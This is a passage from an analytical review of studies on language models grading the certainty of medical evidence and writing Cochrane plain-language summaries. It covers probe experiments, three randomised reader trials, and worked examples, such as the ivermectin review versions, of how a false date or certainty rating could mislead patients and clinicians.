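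The models' certainty grades were no better than guesses. The median model was right 22.2% of the time without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, while picking a grade at random would be right 25% of the time. The models' grades also had almost no correlation with the correct ones (a median of −0.034 without examples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

#### How the readout works

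As a model processes a claim, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Tayebi Arasteh took the hidden state at the claim's last token, h, and calculated a score for each grade k:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, which is why the method is called linear. The next step turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

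pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A program fitted the weights wₖ and constants bₖ to 14,425 claims with known grades, leaving the language model unchanged. Tayebi Arasteh then tested the readout on 3,093 other claims.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one grade, such as "low", it is the chance that a randomly chosen low-grade claim gets a higher "low" score than a randomly chosen claim of another grade, with ties counted as half. Suppose two low-grade claims score 0.8 and 0.4, and three other claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.8 is higher than all three of the other scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the low-grade claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

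Tayebi Arasteh calculated this for each of the four grades and averaged the results. The median across the 22 models was 71.8, so the hidden states contained some information about the grades.

The readout chose the right grade for a median of only 47.0% of the claims. Answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low". AUROC doesn't reward a constant answer in this way, because it gives one a score of 50%, which is chance level.

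The same imbalance affects the stated grades. Tayebi Arasteh excluded any model that gave the same grade in more than 80% of its answers, and calls the resulting comparison conservative. But a model that always answered "low" would have been more accurate than the readout, and this rule would have excluded it.

#### What the grades measured

Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 (96%) were findings from single randomised trials, and no GRADE panel had rated them. Their grades came from a program that estimates each trial's risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh labelled the best quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

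These labels are a poor substitute for certainty of evidence. They cover only one of the five problems that can lower a GRADE rating, they assess one trial at a time, and each trial's label depends on which other trials are in the collection. Since randomised trials start at high under GRADE, a model could reasonably rate such a finding "moderate" and still be marked wrong.

The remaining 741 claims came from two American expert panels and a list of medical practices that later trials overturned. Some of these labels are odd too. Grade D from the US Preventive Services Task Force became "very low" in the collection, even though the Task Force gives a service that grade when it is at least moderately certain that the service does no good or does more harm than good.

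The models also saw only the claim, a sentence or so on what a trial found. It usually contains nothing about how the researchers ran the trial, so an expert in GRADE could not rate the evidence from it either. The low score therefore shows that these models gave grades they had no basis for. The better answer was that the claim alone was not enough, but the prompt required one of the four grades.

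#### Vocabulary rather than hidden knowledge

Tayebi Arasteh's own checks make it unlikely that the models encode how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. A simple classifier that only counts words and word fragments in the claim reached an AUROC of 78.9, compared with 71.8 for the readout, and adding the hidden states made the classifier worse. The readout also worked best on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be strange if it were detecting medical judgement.

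When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two of the grading systems and tested it on a third, the AUROC fell to 52.0, which is chance level. The readout had learned which words go with which grade in one collection, but those words did not help it predict grades in another.

The overall AUROC of 71.8 may partly reflect differences in wording between sources. Every "high" claim came from the expert panels or the list of overturned practices, which are phrased differently from trial findings. If the readout's AUROC for "high" claims was 99, the other three grades would need to average only about 63 to give 71.8 overall. Within a single source, the median AUROC was 59.9.

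The comparison with the stated grades is also uneven. The readout learned what "low" meant in this collection from 14,425 labelled claims, while the models had at most eight. One might expect a gap of about 25 percentage points between them even if the hidden states contained only information about vocabulary.

Tayebi Arasteh is right to advise against relying on the grades these models state, but the evidence for a hidden sense of certainty is much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

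### Which task fails, and for which models

Judging how certain the evidence is is the task models clearly fail. The best evidence is Polzak and colleagues' test, because the models were given the studies and still tended not to give the uncertain answer. It covers the leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Tayebi Arasteh's results show that open models of up to 70 billion parameters will also give a grade when they have nothing to base it on. GPT-5's result of 38.8% also suggests that models fail at this task.

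Models can express certainty in words, but not reliably. ChatGPT-4 kept the broad category in all 275 cancer reviews, but ChatGPT-4o used verbs for three different levels of certainty in one summary, and nobody has counted such errors across many reviews. Apart from missing ratings, there is little evidence that models make mistakes when they copy the ratings.

The newest models these studies tested, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, date from August 2025. Later models may well judge full trial reports better, but they still could not grade the certainty of evidence from a one-sentence finding, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed.

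## Randomised comparisons of AI-written and human-written summaries

Three randomised trials have compared AI-written Cochrane summaries with the published human-written ones. Researchers ran one in Copenhagen, one online from Galway in Ireland, and one among breast cancer patients in Split, Croatia. In all three, the AI text did at least about as well as the human text on readers' ratings or comprehension. But the trials cover only 23 AI summaries in total, and none measured how often uncorrected AI text gives a wrong search date, participant total or certainty rating.

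### How good the published summaries are

Published Cochrane summaries are hard to read. Readers needed a median of more than 15 years of schooling, most of the way through a university degree, to understand those published on all topics up to November 2022. Mijatović and colleagues say the summaries should be at or below a sixth-grade reading level, the level of a child of about 12.

Most Cochrane plain-language summaries are inconclusive. A machine-learning classifier labelled only 8.4% of 8,638 summaries conclusive. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) puts the inconclusive share at 80%, citing *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries* (Banić, Fidahić and colleagues, 2022) and *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries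 and corresponding scientific summaries* (Šuto, Marušić and Buljan, 2023). Experts who read 213 newer summaries for Mijatović and colleagues called only 51.6% inconclusive. Recent reviews may have firmer findings, or the studies may have defined "inconclusive" differently.

When the evidence is weak, the writer has to say so, and an inconclusive summary is better than a firm-sounding one. Cochrane summaries can be hard to read, and a model that fixed this would improve them, but making them more conclusive would usually add errors.

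Human authors often don't follow Cochrane's guidance either. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jelicic Kadic and colleagues, whose title describes the summaries as "highly heterogeneous with low adherence to the standards". The study came out six years before the current template, but the Copenhagen trial found many of the same faults in summaries from late 2024.

### Uncorrected ChatGPT text in Copenhagen

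On 2 December 2024, Ágústsdóttir and colleagues selected the 18 most recently published Cochrane reviews of treatments, apart from two that they had used to develop their prompt. They gave ChatGPT-4o each abstract with a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. They kept the first answer every time and corrected nothing, because they regarded errors as part of the quality of the text. They compared each answer with the published human-written summary of the same review, in identical formatting.

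With several early versions of the prompt, ChatGPT made things up, left things out or changed the meaning. The team chose the final version because it consistently produced accurate and complete text during development.

Thirteen people assessed the summaries without knowing who had written them. Two were members of a Cochrane editorial group, and eleven were laypeople the team recruited through personal networks and social media. All were native Danish speakers reading English. Two editorial members and two laypeople rated each summary, which should give 72 assessments of each kind, but the results contain 69.

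The ChatGPT summaries scored higher than the human-written ones on every rating, with median scores out of 10 of 9 against 8 for information, 10 against 8 for readability, and 9 against 8 for level of detail. The assessors considered the ChatGPT summary good enough to submit with the review in 44 of 69 assessments (64%), and the human-written one in 25 of 69 (36%).

The two Cochrane assessors also scored each summary on a ten-item checklist. The table shows how often they considered each item fulfilled.

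| Checklist item | ChatGPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the template's headings | 100% | 83% |
| Descriptive title | 100% | 67% |
| Satisfactory key messages | 89% | 69% |
| Introduces topic and aims | 100% | 94% |
| Explains the methods | 97% | 92% |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limitations sufficiently | 64% | 36% |
| Reports how current the evidence is | 97% | 100% |
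| Everyday language without jargon | 75% | 61% |
| Follows the style rules | 97% | 89% |

The human figures are rather poor for an organisation that had published a detailed template almost three years earlier. The limitations section matters most, because readers learn there why the reviewers aren't certain. Human authors described the limitations well enough in only 36% of assessments. ChatGPT did much better at 64%, but its explanations were still judged inadequate in about a third of assessments.

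Part of ChatGPT's lead comes from the study's design. ChatGPT had instructions to follow the 2022 guidance, but nobody knows how closely the human authors tried to follow it. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future trial should give human writers the same instructions. The lead on headings and titles would probably shrink a lot in such a trial.

#### Who did the rating

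The two Cochrane assessors were co-authors of the paper. They must have been the second and third of its three authors, because only the first knew which texts were AI-written. Together they supplied all the checklist scores and about half of the other ratings.

The assessors didn't know who had written each text, which reduced the risk of bias. But the team had shown them the pilot summaries before the trial and had adjusted the prompt's formatting after feedback from two of them. The co-authors had also stated the hypothesis that ChatGPT was just as good as humans. If they suspected from the style that ChatGPT had written a summary, their ratings could have favoured it. The checklist results would be much more convincing if two outside editors had done the ratings.

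The number of summaries is also small for the claims made. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group to show that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin Δ:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / Δ²

The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% significance level and 90% power, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The team used a margin of 1 point and assumed a standard deviation of 1, which gives 17.1, rounded up to 18 summaries per group. They had estimated the standard deviation by dividing the range of scores in an earlier study by four. The scores in this trial had ranges of 6 to 9 points, so the same rule gives a standard deviation between 1.5 and 2.25. A standard deviation of 2 would require 69 summaries per group.

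Each group had 69 assessments, but these came from only 18 reviews and 13 people, and four ratings of the same text provide less information than ratings of four different texts. The p-values are therefore too small, because they were calculated as if every assessment were independent. ChatGPT did better on every scale, so a better analysis would probably not show it to be clearly worse, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

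The ChatGPT and human-written texts scored almost the same on readability formulas. Both had a median Flesch score of 43, a level suited to college graduates. On Lix, a Scandinavian index based on sentence length and long words, the ChatGPT text scored 47 and the human text 50, where lower is easier. People found the ChatGPT text much easier to read even though its words and sentences were hardly any simpler, perhaps because it was better organised.

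#### A point for having a date

ChatGPT's summaries scored 97% and the human summaries 100% on the currency item, "Reports how current evidence is". These scores don't show whether the search dates were correct, because an assessor can award the point on finding the words "The evidence is up to date to", whatever month follows. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues do not describe anyone comparing the dates with those in the reviews.

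A summary that gave the date as February 2019 would score as well as one that gave July 2016. The checklist also has no item for whether participant totals are correct, so a summary with an invented total, like the three that Claude 2 produced for Ovelman and colleagues, could still get the point for its results.

The dates in the Copenhagen summaries were probably correct, because ChatGPT, unlike the BART models, received whole abstracts, which normally include the search date.

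Two Cochrane editors scored each of the 18 ChatGPT summaries, so the 97% represents 35 passes out of 36 scores. The editors therefore disagreed about whether one summary reported how current the evidence was. If they can disagree about whether a date is there, scores on less clear-cut items, such as whether the limitations are sufficient, probably depend a good deal on who is scoring.

Anyone could check the dates in the 18 ChatGPT summaries against the 18 reviews in an afternoon, because the team put the summaries and the list of reviews in a public repository. Even if every date were right, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would extend to about 19%, so a larger set would be better.

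Ágústsdóttir and colleagues suggest that their longer prompt explains why their results differ from those of Bardach and colleagues, who found the content of ChatGPT's summaries inadequate. The prompt may help, but the two results are not very different, because most of the review authors who replied to Bardach and colleagues would also have used the text with minimal edits. The bigger difference is that those review authors, unlike someone who sees only the summary, knew what the certainty ratings should be and could object to the key messages.

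### HIET-1, a trial of corrected summaries

The largest of the three trials is HIET-1, the first in a series called the Health Information Effectiveness Trials. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) randomised 465 adults to read either three AI-assisted summaries or the published, human-written summaries of the same reviews. The trial's registry record, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), lists recruitment in the United States from 1 to 15 September 2025. Readers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had to rate their English reading at least 7 out of 10.

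In the protocol, which Devane, Pope and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, "AI-assisted" meant that ChatGPT would write a first draft and people would then review and edit it. Two experts would review the draft and ask for changes in up to three rounds, another expert would do a final edit, and a member of the public would check that it was clear. ChatGPT would get the full review if it fitted within the model's input limit, or the main sections if it didn't, which was more than the abstracts used in Copenhagen. The team planned to use reviews published after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't draw on a version in its training data.

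This checking found numerical errors in the AI text, and people corrected them before the trial began, so no reader in the trial saw them. The trial's abstract doesn't specify which numbers were wrong. They could have been participant totals, effect sizes or something less important. Because HIET-1 tested a model supervised by experts, its results don't apply to a summary that a patient gets by pasting a review into a chatbot.

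#### The non-inferiority result

The main outcome was comprehension, which the team measured with ten multiple-choice questions on each summary. Readers of the AI-assisted summaries got 88.9% right and readers of the human summaries 89.0%. The difference was −0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.0. (The two percentages are rounded, which is why they appear to differ by more.)

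A non-inferiority trial tests whether one option is no worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here the margin was 10 percentage points, or one question out of ten. For a score where higher is better, the condition is

lower limit of the interval for (AI − human) > −10

The lower limit is −1.9, so HIET-1 passes easily. The data are consistent with people who read the AI-written summaries doing up to about 2 points worse, but not 10 points worse.

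This is stronger than finding "no significant difference", which can result from a trial being too small. With five people in each group and the same spread of scores, the interval would run from about −15 to +15. The difference would not be significant because the interval includes zero, but the AI summaries could still be 15 points worse.

Both the protocol and the published abstract mistakenly state the rule as a comparison of the upper limit with +10, when the lower limit is the one that matters. The table shows the outcome under each rule for the real result and two invented ones.

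| Interval for AI minus human | Correct rule: lower limit above −10 | Rule as stated: upper limit not above +10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.9 to 2.0 (HIET-1) | Passes | Passes |
| −15 to +15 (invented: five people per group) | Fails | Fails |
| −22 to −18 (invented: AI text much harder to understand) | Fails | Passes |

Under the rule as stated, worse AI summaries would pass more easily. This doesn't change the conclusion here because the actual interval satisfies both the stated rule and the correct one. The next trial in the series compares AI-assisted and human-made podcasts, and its registry record, ISRCTN's *Helping people understand health research* (2025), gives the rule in the correct direction.

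A higher reading grade is worse, so the upper limit is the correct one to compare with the margin. The average grade was 8.20 for the AI-assisted summaries and 8.38 for the human ones, but the upper limit for the difference was 1.72 grades and the margin was 1, so the team could not show non-inferiority. This is unsurprising with only three texts in each group. On another formula, Flesch Reading Ease, the AI-assisted text was clearly easier, scoring 63 against 50.

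#### What the average can hide

Three of the ten questions were about the facts that models get wrong. According to the protocol, one was about how current the evidence is, one about the size of the evidence base and one about how strong or certain the evidence is. The other seven covered the health problem, the aims and methods, the benefits and harms, and the main limitations.

A large difference on a single question therefore makes only a small difference to the average. If readers did equally well on the other nine questions, a lower limit of −1.9 points would mean that the share who got the date right could be 19 percentage points lower with the AI-assisted text. If every reader of the human summaries got the date right and every reader of the AI-assisted ones got it wrong, the average would fall by exactly the 10-point margin. Results for each question would show much better than the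 total whether readers learned how old and how certain the evidence was.

Readers in both groups missed only about one question in ten, so a better summary could have raised scores only slightly. People who rate their reading highly and take surveys for money may find these texts easier than many patients would.

#### The part that could find a false fact

HIET-1 included a check that could have caught a false date or total. Under the protocol, two experts compare every statement in each summary with the full Cochrane review and look for incorrect, irrelevant, missing and outdated information. The registry record describes a weaker plan, in which the experts would compare the AI summaries with the human ones, so an AI summary would have lost points for being correct where the human one was wrong.

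All the summaries in both groups met the quality and safety standards, but only three were AI-assisted, and people had already corrected the AI text in those. Even if these three were a random sample of AI-assisted summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 0 to 71%. The number of errors in the first drafts would better measure how the model performs on its own.

### Breast cancer patients in Split

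The trial in Split, published in October 2026, recruited 133 patients with breast cancer that had not spread. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 66 read AI-written summaries in Croatian and 67 read the original Croatian Cochrane summaries. Each patient read about exercise during treatment given after surgery and about psychological support, topics that the readers in Copenhagen and in HIET-1 had no particular reason to care about.

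ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI versions. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, it worked from the reviews' scientific abstracts. After reading a summary, patients rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to do what it described. This was the main outcome, and it is closer to a real decision than a quiz is. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and patients' confidence in their decision, all straight after reading.

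There was no significant overall difference on any of these. However, the comparison between AI and human text came out differently for the two topics on comprehension, intention and confidence. The researchers' model was of this kind:

score = β₀ + β₁ × AI + β₂ × topic + β₃ × (AI × topic) + u + e

"AI" is 1 for patients who read the AI text and 0 for the others, and "topic" is 0 for one review and 1 for the other. Because each patient rated two summaries, u accounts for patients who tend to give high scores to everything. The remaining variation is e. β₃ is the amount by which the AI text's advantage changes between topics. If the AI text were 6 points better on exercise and 6 points worse on psychological support (invented figures), its average effect would be zero even though the AI and human summaries scored differently on both topics.

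Patients felt more confident in their decision after reading the AI summary on psychological support than after reading the original, which was the clearest difference within a single topic.

The trial had only one AI text per topic, so it can't show that ChatGPT is better at psychology than at exercise. The difference may be due to those two texts or the two originals, and another run of the same prompt could have given a different result.

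The researchers also tested for equivalence, which requires the difference to be small in both directions. The results supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence. These tests were not part of the original plan, so they deserve less weight than the non-inferiority result of HIET-1.

People may have been more confident because the AI text explained the options better. But dropping "probably" from a summary would also make them more confident. Šuto Pavičić and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's versions of cancer summaries sounded more confident than the published ones. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the AI text's wording with the review's certainty ratings.

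### Full marks for a false sentence

Comprehension scores measure whether a reader took in what the summary says. Suppose a review's search ended in July 2016, but the summary gives the date as February 2019. If the answer key for a quiz question about how current the evidence is comes from the summary, a reader who picks February 2019 will be marked correct.

Devane and colleagues planned to assess comprehension "directly on the summaries themselves", which suits a test of whether a text is clear. If they instead took the answer key from the review, careful readers of a summary with a false date would lose a point. This would look like poor understanding unless someone went back and checked the summary. With ten questions, one wrong date would also lower the score by only a tenth.

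Trust ratings have the same weakness. HIET-1 readers rated statements including "I am confident in the accuracy of the information in this summary," but they had no review to compare the summary with. They could judge only how accurate it seemed, and might have rated the uncorrected drafts just as highly. The average trust score was 3.98 out of 5 for the AI-assisted summaries and 3.91 for the human ones. The lower limit for the difference was −0.04, well within the margin of 0.5.

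In the randomised study *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, people who didn't know that AI was involved gave higher trust ratings to a simplified brain scan report than to the original. The researchers caution that readers may trust a text more merely because it is easy to read, even if it is no more reliable. The same caution applies to AI-written Cochrane summaries, because language models write fluent prose.

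Accuracy has to be measured separately, by comparing the text with its source. Researchers have done this more often for scan reports than for Cochrane summaries. Patients generally felt they understood scan reports better after a model had rewritten them, but in 13 studies about 7% of the rewritten reports contained an error. About 1% contained a clinically significant error, though that figure comes from only two studies.

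### Readers couldn't tell which text was AI

Two of the trials asked readers to guess who had written the text. If readers could recognise AI summaries, they could at least take extra care with them.

| Trial | AI text taken for AI | Human text taken for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 20% | 42% |
| HIET-1 | 56.3% | 55.4% |

In Copenhagen, readers suspected ChatGPT twice as often when a human had written the summary as when ChatGPT had. Some declined to guess. Of the 108 guesses made, 40 (37%) were correct, which is worse than chance. Readers had rated the ChatGPT text as clearer, so they may have assumed that ChatGPT wrote the less clear summary.

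The HIET-1 readers were more inclined to suspect AI, but they suspected it equally often in both kinds of text. So although 56.3% correctly identified the AI-assisted summaries, the readers could not tell them apart from the human-written ones. The AI text had been through several rounds of human editing, but that can't fully explain the result, because the Copenhagen readers did no better with unedited text.

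With a label, readers would know that AI wrote a summary, which they can't work out for themselves. The radiology researchers mention an earlier study in which people trusted explanations of their scan reports less when they knew that AI had translated them. But a label doesn't show which sentence is wrong, so it would probably lower trust in a correct search date as much as in an invented one.

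## How these errors can mislead patients and clinicians

A reader can pass a comprehension test on a summary with a false search date, and can rate that summary as trustworthy. Whether the false date does any damage depends on what the reader does next. The argument that it can runs as follows:

1. The search date, the participant total and the certainty of the evidence tell a reader how far to trust the main finding.
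2. A false value for any of them looks as plausible as the true one.
3. A reader who believes the false value has less reason to check it.
4. The reader therefore trusts the finding too much or too little, and may accept or refuse a treatment because of it.

Researchers have tested some of the ways these errors could mislead readers, mostly with texts other than Cochrane summaries. They have studied readers' responses to certainty much more than their responses to dates or participant numbers.

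### Readers assume good evidence unless told otherwise

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the graphic rated the evidence as high quality, as low quality or not at all. People who saw the low rating trusted the information less than people who saw no rating, and they thought eye protection was less effective. In one of the study's two experiments, they were also less inclined to wear it.

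The original graphic, from The Lancet, rated the certainty of this evidence as low, so people who saw a "high" rating were like readers of a summary that overstates certainty. They reacted much like people who saw no rating, so leaving a rating out may mislead readers about as much as inflating it.

The effects were small. People who saw no rating trusted the graphic more than people who saw "low", by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw no rating would trust the graphic more than a randomly chosen person who saw "low" about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the rating made no difference.

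Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, which reports three experiments with 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read an estimate of how many people with COVID-19 would die. A warning that the evidence was weak or of uncertain quality reduced their trust and their willingness to base decisions on the figure. In the first experiment, the warning explained only 1.5% of the variation in trust and 0.8% of the variation in willingness.

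*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, 2025) reports stronger effects on people's intentions in trials in the US and Norway. Participants read about a study of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Among Americans whose text didn't mention the uncertainty, 36% said they would probably wear glasses, or recommend them, during a surge in cases. The share was about 21 percentage points lower when the text explained the uncertainty, in plain or GRADE language, and also gave a margin of error. In Norway, three of the versions that described the uncertainty lowered the share by 14 to 19 points, from 23%. These were secondary results, and the wording made no clear difference to what people said they would do when there were few cases.

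Even when the text was right, many readers misjudged how uncertain the benefit was. Only 37% of the Americans who read the plain wording without a margin of error judged this correctly, compared with 21% of those who read nothing about the uncertainty.

*Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, 2020) reports a trial in which the way uncertainty was expressed had almost no effect on readers. Germans were asked to imagine that they had tinnitus and had already tried several treatments without success. Some read that studies "show" that an invented drug can reduce tinnitus, and others read that studies "indicate" that it may. The two groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the drug was or in their intention to take it. Adding that only a few people had taken part in the studies made no more difference than a general remark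 that more research was needed.

The stronger sentence in that trial was still hedged, since "can reduce" claims less than "reduces". People who imagine that nothing has helped them may also want to try a new drug however weak the evidence is. The result is still a reason not to assume that one wrong verb will sway a patient. A summary that drops an explicit statement such as "we have little confidence in the evidence" probably does more harm than one that swaps "probably" for "may". Clinicians who know Cochrane's wording code may pay more attention to the verb. None of these experiments varied the search date.

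### Plausible numbers, and what experts feared in 2023

*Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews* (Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2023) includes some early examples of false values that look right. The researchers gave three language models (Galactica, BioMedLM and ChatGPT) the titles of recent Cochrane reviews and had them write 128 summaries of the evidence. One summary reported 22 trials with 1,503 patients. The real review also had 22 trials, but 3,393 participants. The researchers list this summary as an example of agreement with the real review, because the number of trials matched.

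In a summary about stem cells for premature babies, ChatGPT also wrote that a systematic search had covered studies up to March 2021. The model had only a title, so it had no basis for that date.

In March and April 2023, Yun and colleagues showed a few such texts to each of 16 systematic review experts from five countries. Every expert found at least some of them almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance. About half would have used a model for a first draft, and several suggested using one for plain language summaries. But ten worried about misleading conclusions, and eleven worried about people getting medical evidence directly from a model.

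One researcher said even small errors could mislead people, for instance if a model were to "associate the wrong number with the wrong outcome". The researcher also said it "can be a disaster" if a doctor prescribes something based on a false claim.

These interviews are out of date because the models had no source text and had to make up details that a model with the abstract could copy. Only one of the experts had used a language model for work on reviews, and the experts described harms they expected rather than harms they had seen. Their point about small numerical errors still applies, because a model with the full review can also take a figure from the wrong row of a table.

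Later evidence supports the idea that readers don't notice errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave inaccurate AI answers to medical questions an average trust score of 4.06, compared with 4.26 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers. If people barely notice that a whole answer is poor, they are unlikely to notice one wrong month in an otherwise correct summary.

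In a June 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 69% of adults who used AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether it was true. KFF did not test whether they could. Readers in the randomised trials couldn't recognise which summaries were AI-written, so they had no cue to be more careful with them.

### Whether readers go on to check

Fewer people open a source when Google shows an AI summary above its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits.

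This was not an experiment, and Google showed summaries more often for long searches and for questions, some of which a sentence or two could answer. Most of the searches probably had nothing to do with health, and people may check more carefully when choosing a treatment. But the 1% suggests that a link to the Cochrane review under an AI summary wouldn't protect many readers from a false search date.

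A patient can also check with a doctor. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 58% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Those who had not followed up made up about 12% of all adults. Many of them may have asked about something minor, so the share of adults who made a medical decision based only on a chatbot's answer may be lower. Still, 19% of adults had used AI to understand or compare treatments, the use for which the certainty of the evidence matters most.

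The American broadcaster PBS reported that the findings suggest AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care. About eight in ten adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year. Seeing a doctor is a safeguard, but to correct a patient's false belief about the evidence, the doctor would have to ask what the patient had read or already know the evidence.

### One review in two versions

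Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic medicine that researchers tested against COVID-19. Popp, Stegemann and colleagues published the Cochrane review *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19* in July 2021, and Cochrane updated it in June 2022. The update changed the search date, the participant total and an important certainty rating. In the table, a risk ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with ivermectin.

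| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Search date | 26 May 2021 | 16 December 2021, or April 2022 for trials with over 1,000 people |
| Size of the review | 14 studies, 1,678 people | 11 trials, 3,409 people |
| Deaths among outpatients | Risk ratio 0.33 (0.01 to 8.05); 422 people | Risk ratio 0.77 (0.47 to 1.25); 2,860 people |
| Certainty for outpatient deaths | Very low | Moderate |
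| Deaths among hospital patients | Risk ratio 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51); 185 people | Risk ratio 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51); 230 people |
| Certainty for hospital deaths | Very low | Very low |
| Conclusion | Uncertain whether ivermectin works or is safe | Outpatients: no benefit (low to high certainty, depending on the outcome). Hospital patients: still uncertain about deaths, worsening and serious unwanted events; no benefit for improvement, clearing the virus or unwanted events overall (low certainty) |

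For outpatients, the main change was that the 2022 evidence gave a fairly good idea of ivermectin's effect on deaths, which was unknown on the 2021 evidence. If 10 in 1,000 outpatients would die without ivermectin (an invented figure), the number of deaths with the drug could plausibly be anything from almost none to about 80 on the 2021 evidence, and from about 5 to 12 on the 2022 evidence. Some benefit or harm is still possible, which is why the summary's wording is "probably makes little or no difference" rather than a statement that the drug has no effect.

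Suppose that a model summarises the 2021 version but gives 16 December 2021 as the search date. This could happen if the model had seen both versions in training, or if it made up a date. The summary would read: "We don't know whether ivermectin leads to more or fewer deaths in outpatients (2 studies, 422 people). The evidence is up to date to 16 December 2021." This is false because it combines the findings of one version with the search date of the other. A reader would conclude that almost seven more months of research had failed to answer the question.

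#### A patient with mild COVID-19

A patient reading this in mid-2022 might decide to try the drug. Cochrane's plain language summary of the 2021 version describes it as cheap, with few unwanted effects, so a patient who believes nobody knows whether it prevents deaths may feel there is little to lose. The correct summary of the 2022 version reports that the drug probably makes little or no difference, which is a much better reason not to take it.

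The false date might not change this patient's choice, though. The key messages of both versions state that the reviewers found no evidence to support using ivermectin for COVID-19, so someone who reads only those messages gets essentially the same answer from either version.

Omitting the certainty rating would be more dangerous here than giving the wrong date. The risk ratio for hospital deaths is 0.60 in both versions of the review, so a model could write that ivermectin "reduced deaths in hospital by 40%". That matches the risk ratio, but the confidence interval runs from 86% fewer deaths to about two and a half times as many. If the model also cited the review's total of 3,409 people instead of the 230 analysed for this outcome, a very uncertain result would look like strong evidence that ivermectin saves lives.

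#### A clinician deciding whether to search for newer trials

A clinician checking for newer trials can sensibly start from the review's search date. If the summary gives that date as 16 December 2021 but the reviewers stopped searching on 26 May, neither they nor the clinician will have looked for trials published in the months between.

If the stated search date is too late, a clinician who looks only for newer trials can miss those published between the true date and the stated one, a period of about two and a half years in one of the amnioinfusion summaries. A date that is too early wastes the clinician's time on trials the reviewers had already considered, but doesn't cause any to be missed.

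Besides missing newer trials, the clinician would not know that the reviewers dropped seven of the 14 original studies for the 2022 version, six because the researchers hadn't registered them in advance and one because it wasn't randomised. The clinician would still be relying on those seven studies, and a search for new trials would not necessarily reveal that the reviewers had rejected them.

For the 2022 version, reviewers searched for trials of over 1,000 people up to April 2022, but for smaller trials only up to 16 December 2021. A summary that gave only "April 2022" would be right about the larger trials but would make the search for smaller ones seem about four months more recent than it was.

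#### A conclusion that reversed

A summary of the Cochrane review on vitamin D for asthma would be wrong if it gave the old finding with the new date. The 2016 review found that vitamin D reduced the risk of asthma attacks. The 2023 update included more studies, and Cochrane's *Does vitamin D reduce risk of severe asthma attacks* reports that vitamin D did not protect against severe attacks or improve control of symptoms. Martineau, who worked on both reviews, says the new finding overturns the earlier conclusions.

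A patient who read the 2016 result under a 2023 date would take vitamin D believing that current evidence supported it. Cochrane reports that the update found no harm in taking it, so the main danger would be relying on vitamin D in place of a treatment that works.

### When a wrong rating changes the choice

Many slips won't change a decision, and a simple calculation shows which ones can. Suppose that a treatment, if it works as the trials suggest, helps b people in every 1,000 who take it. It harms c people in every 1,000, equally seriously, whether it works or not. If p is the probability that the benefit is real, taking the treatment is worthwhile on balance when

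p × b > c, or p > c / b

Suppose a drug would prevent 20 strokes per 1,000 people if it works, but causes 8 equally serious bleeds either way. The benefit outweighs the harm only if the probability that the drug works is above a threshold of 8/20, or 0.4. GRADE doesn't attach probabilities to its levels, but suppose a reader takes high certainty to mean a probability of 0.95, moderate 0.8 and low 0.35. All these figures are invented.

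| Review's rating | Rating the summary implies | What the reader does | Result per 1,000 such readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Takes the drug | 7 strokes prevented on average, 8 bleeds caused |
| Moderate | Low | Refuses the drug | 16 strokes not prevented on average, 8 bleeds avoided |
| Moderate | High | Takes the drug, as with the correct rating | No change |

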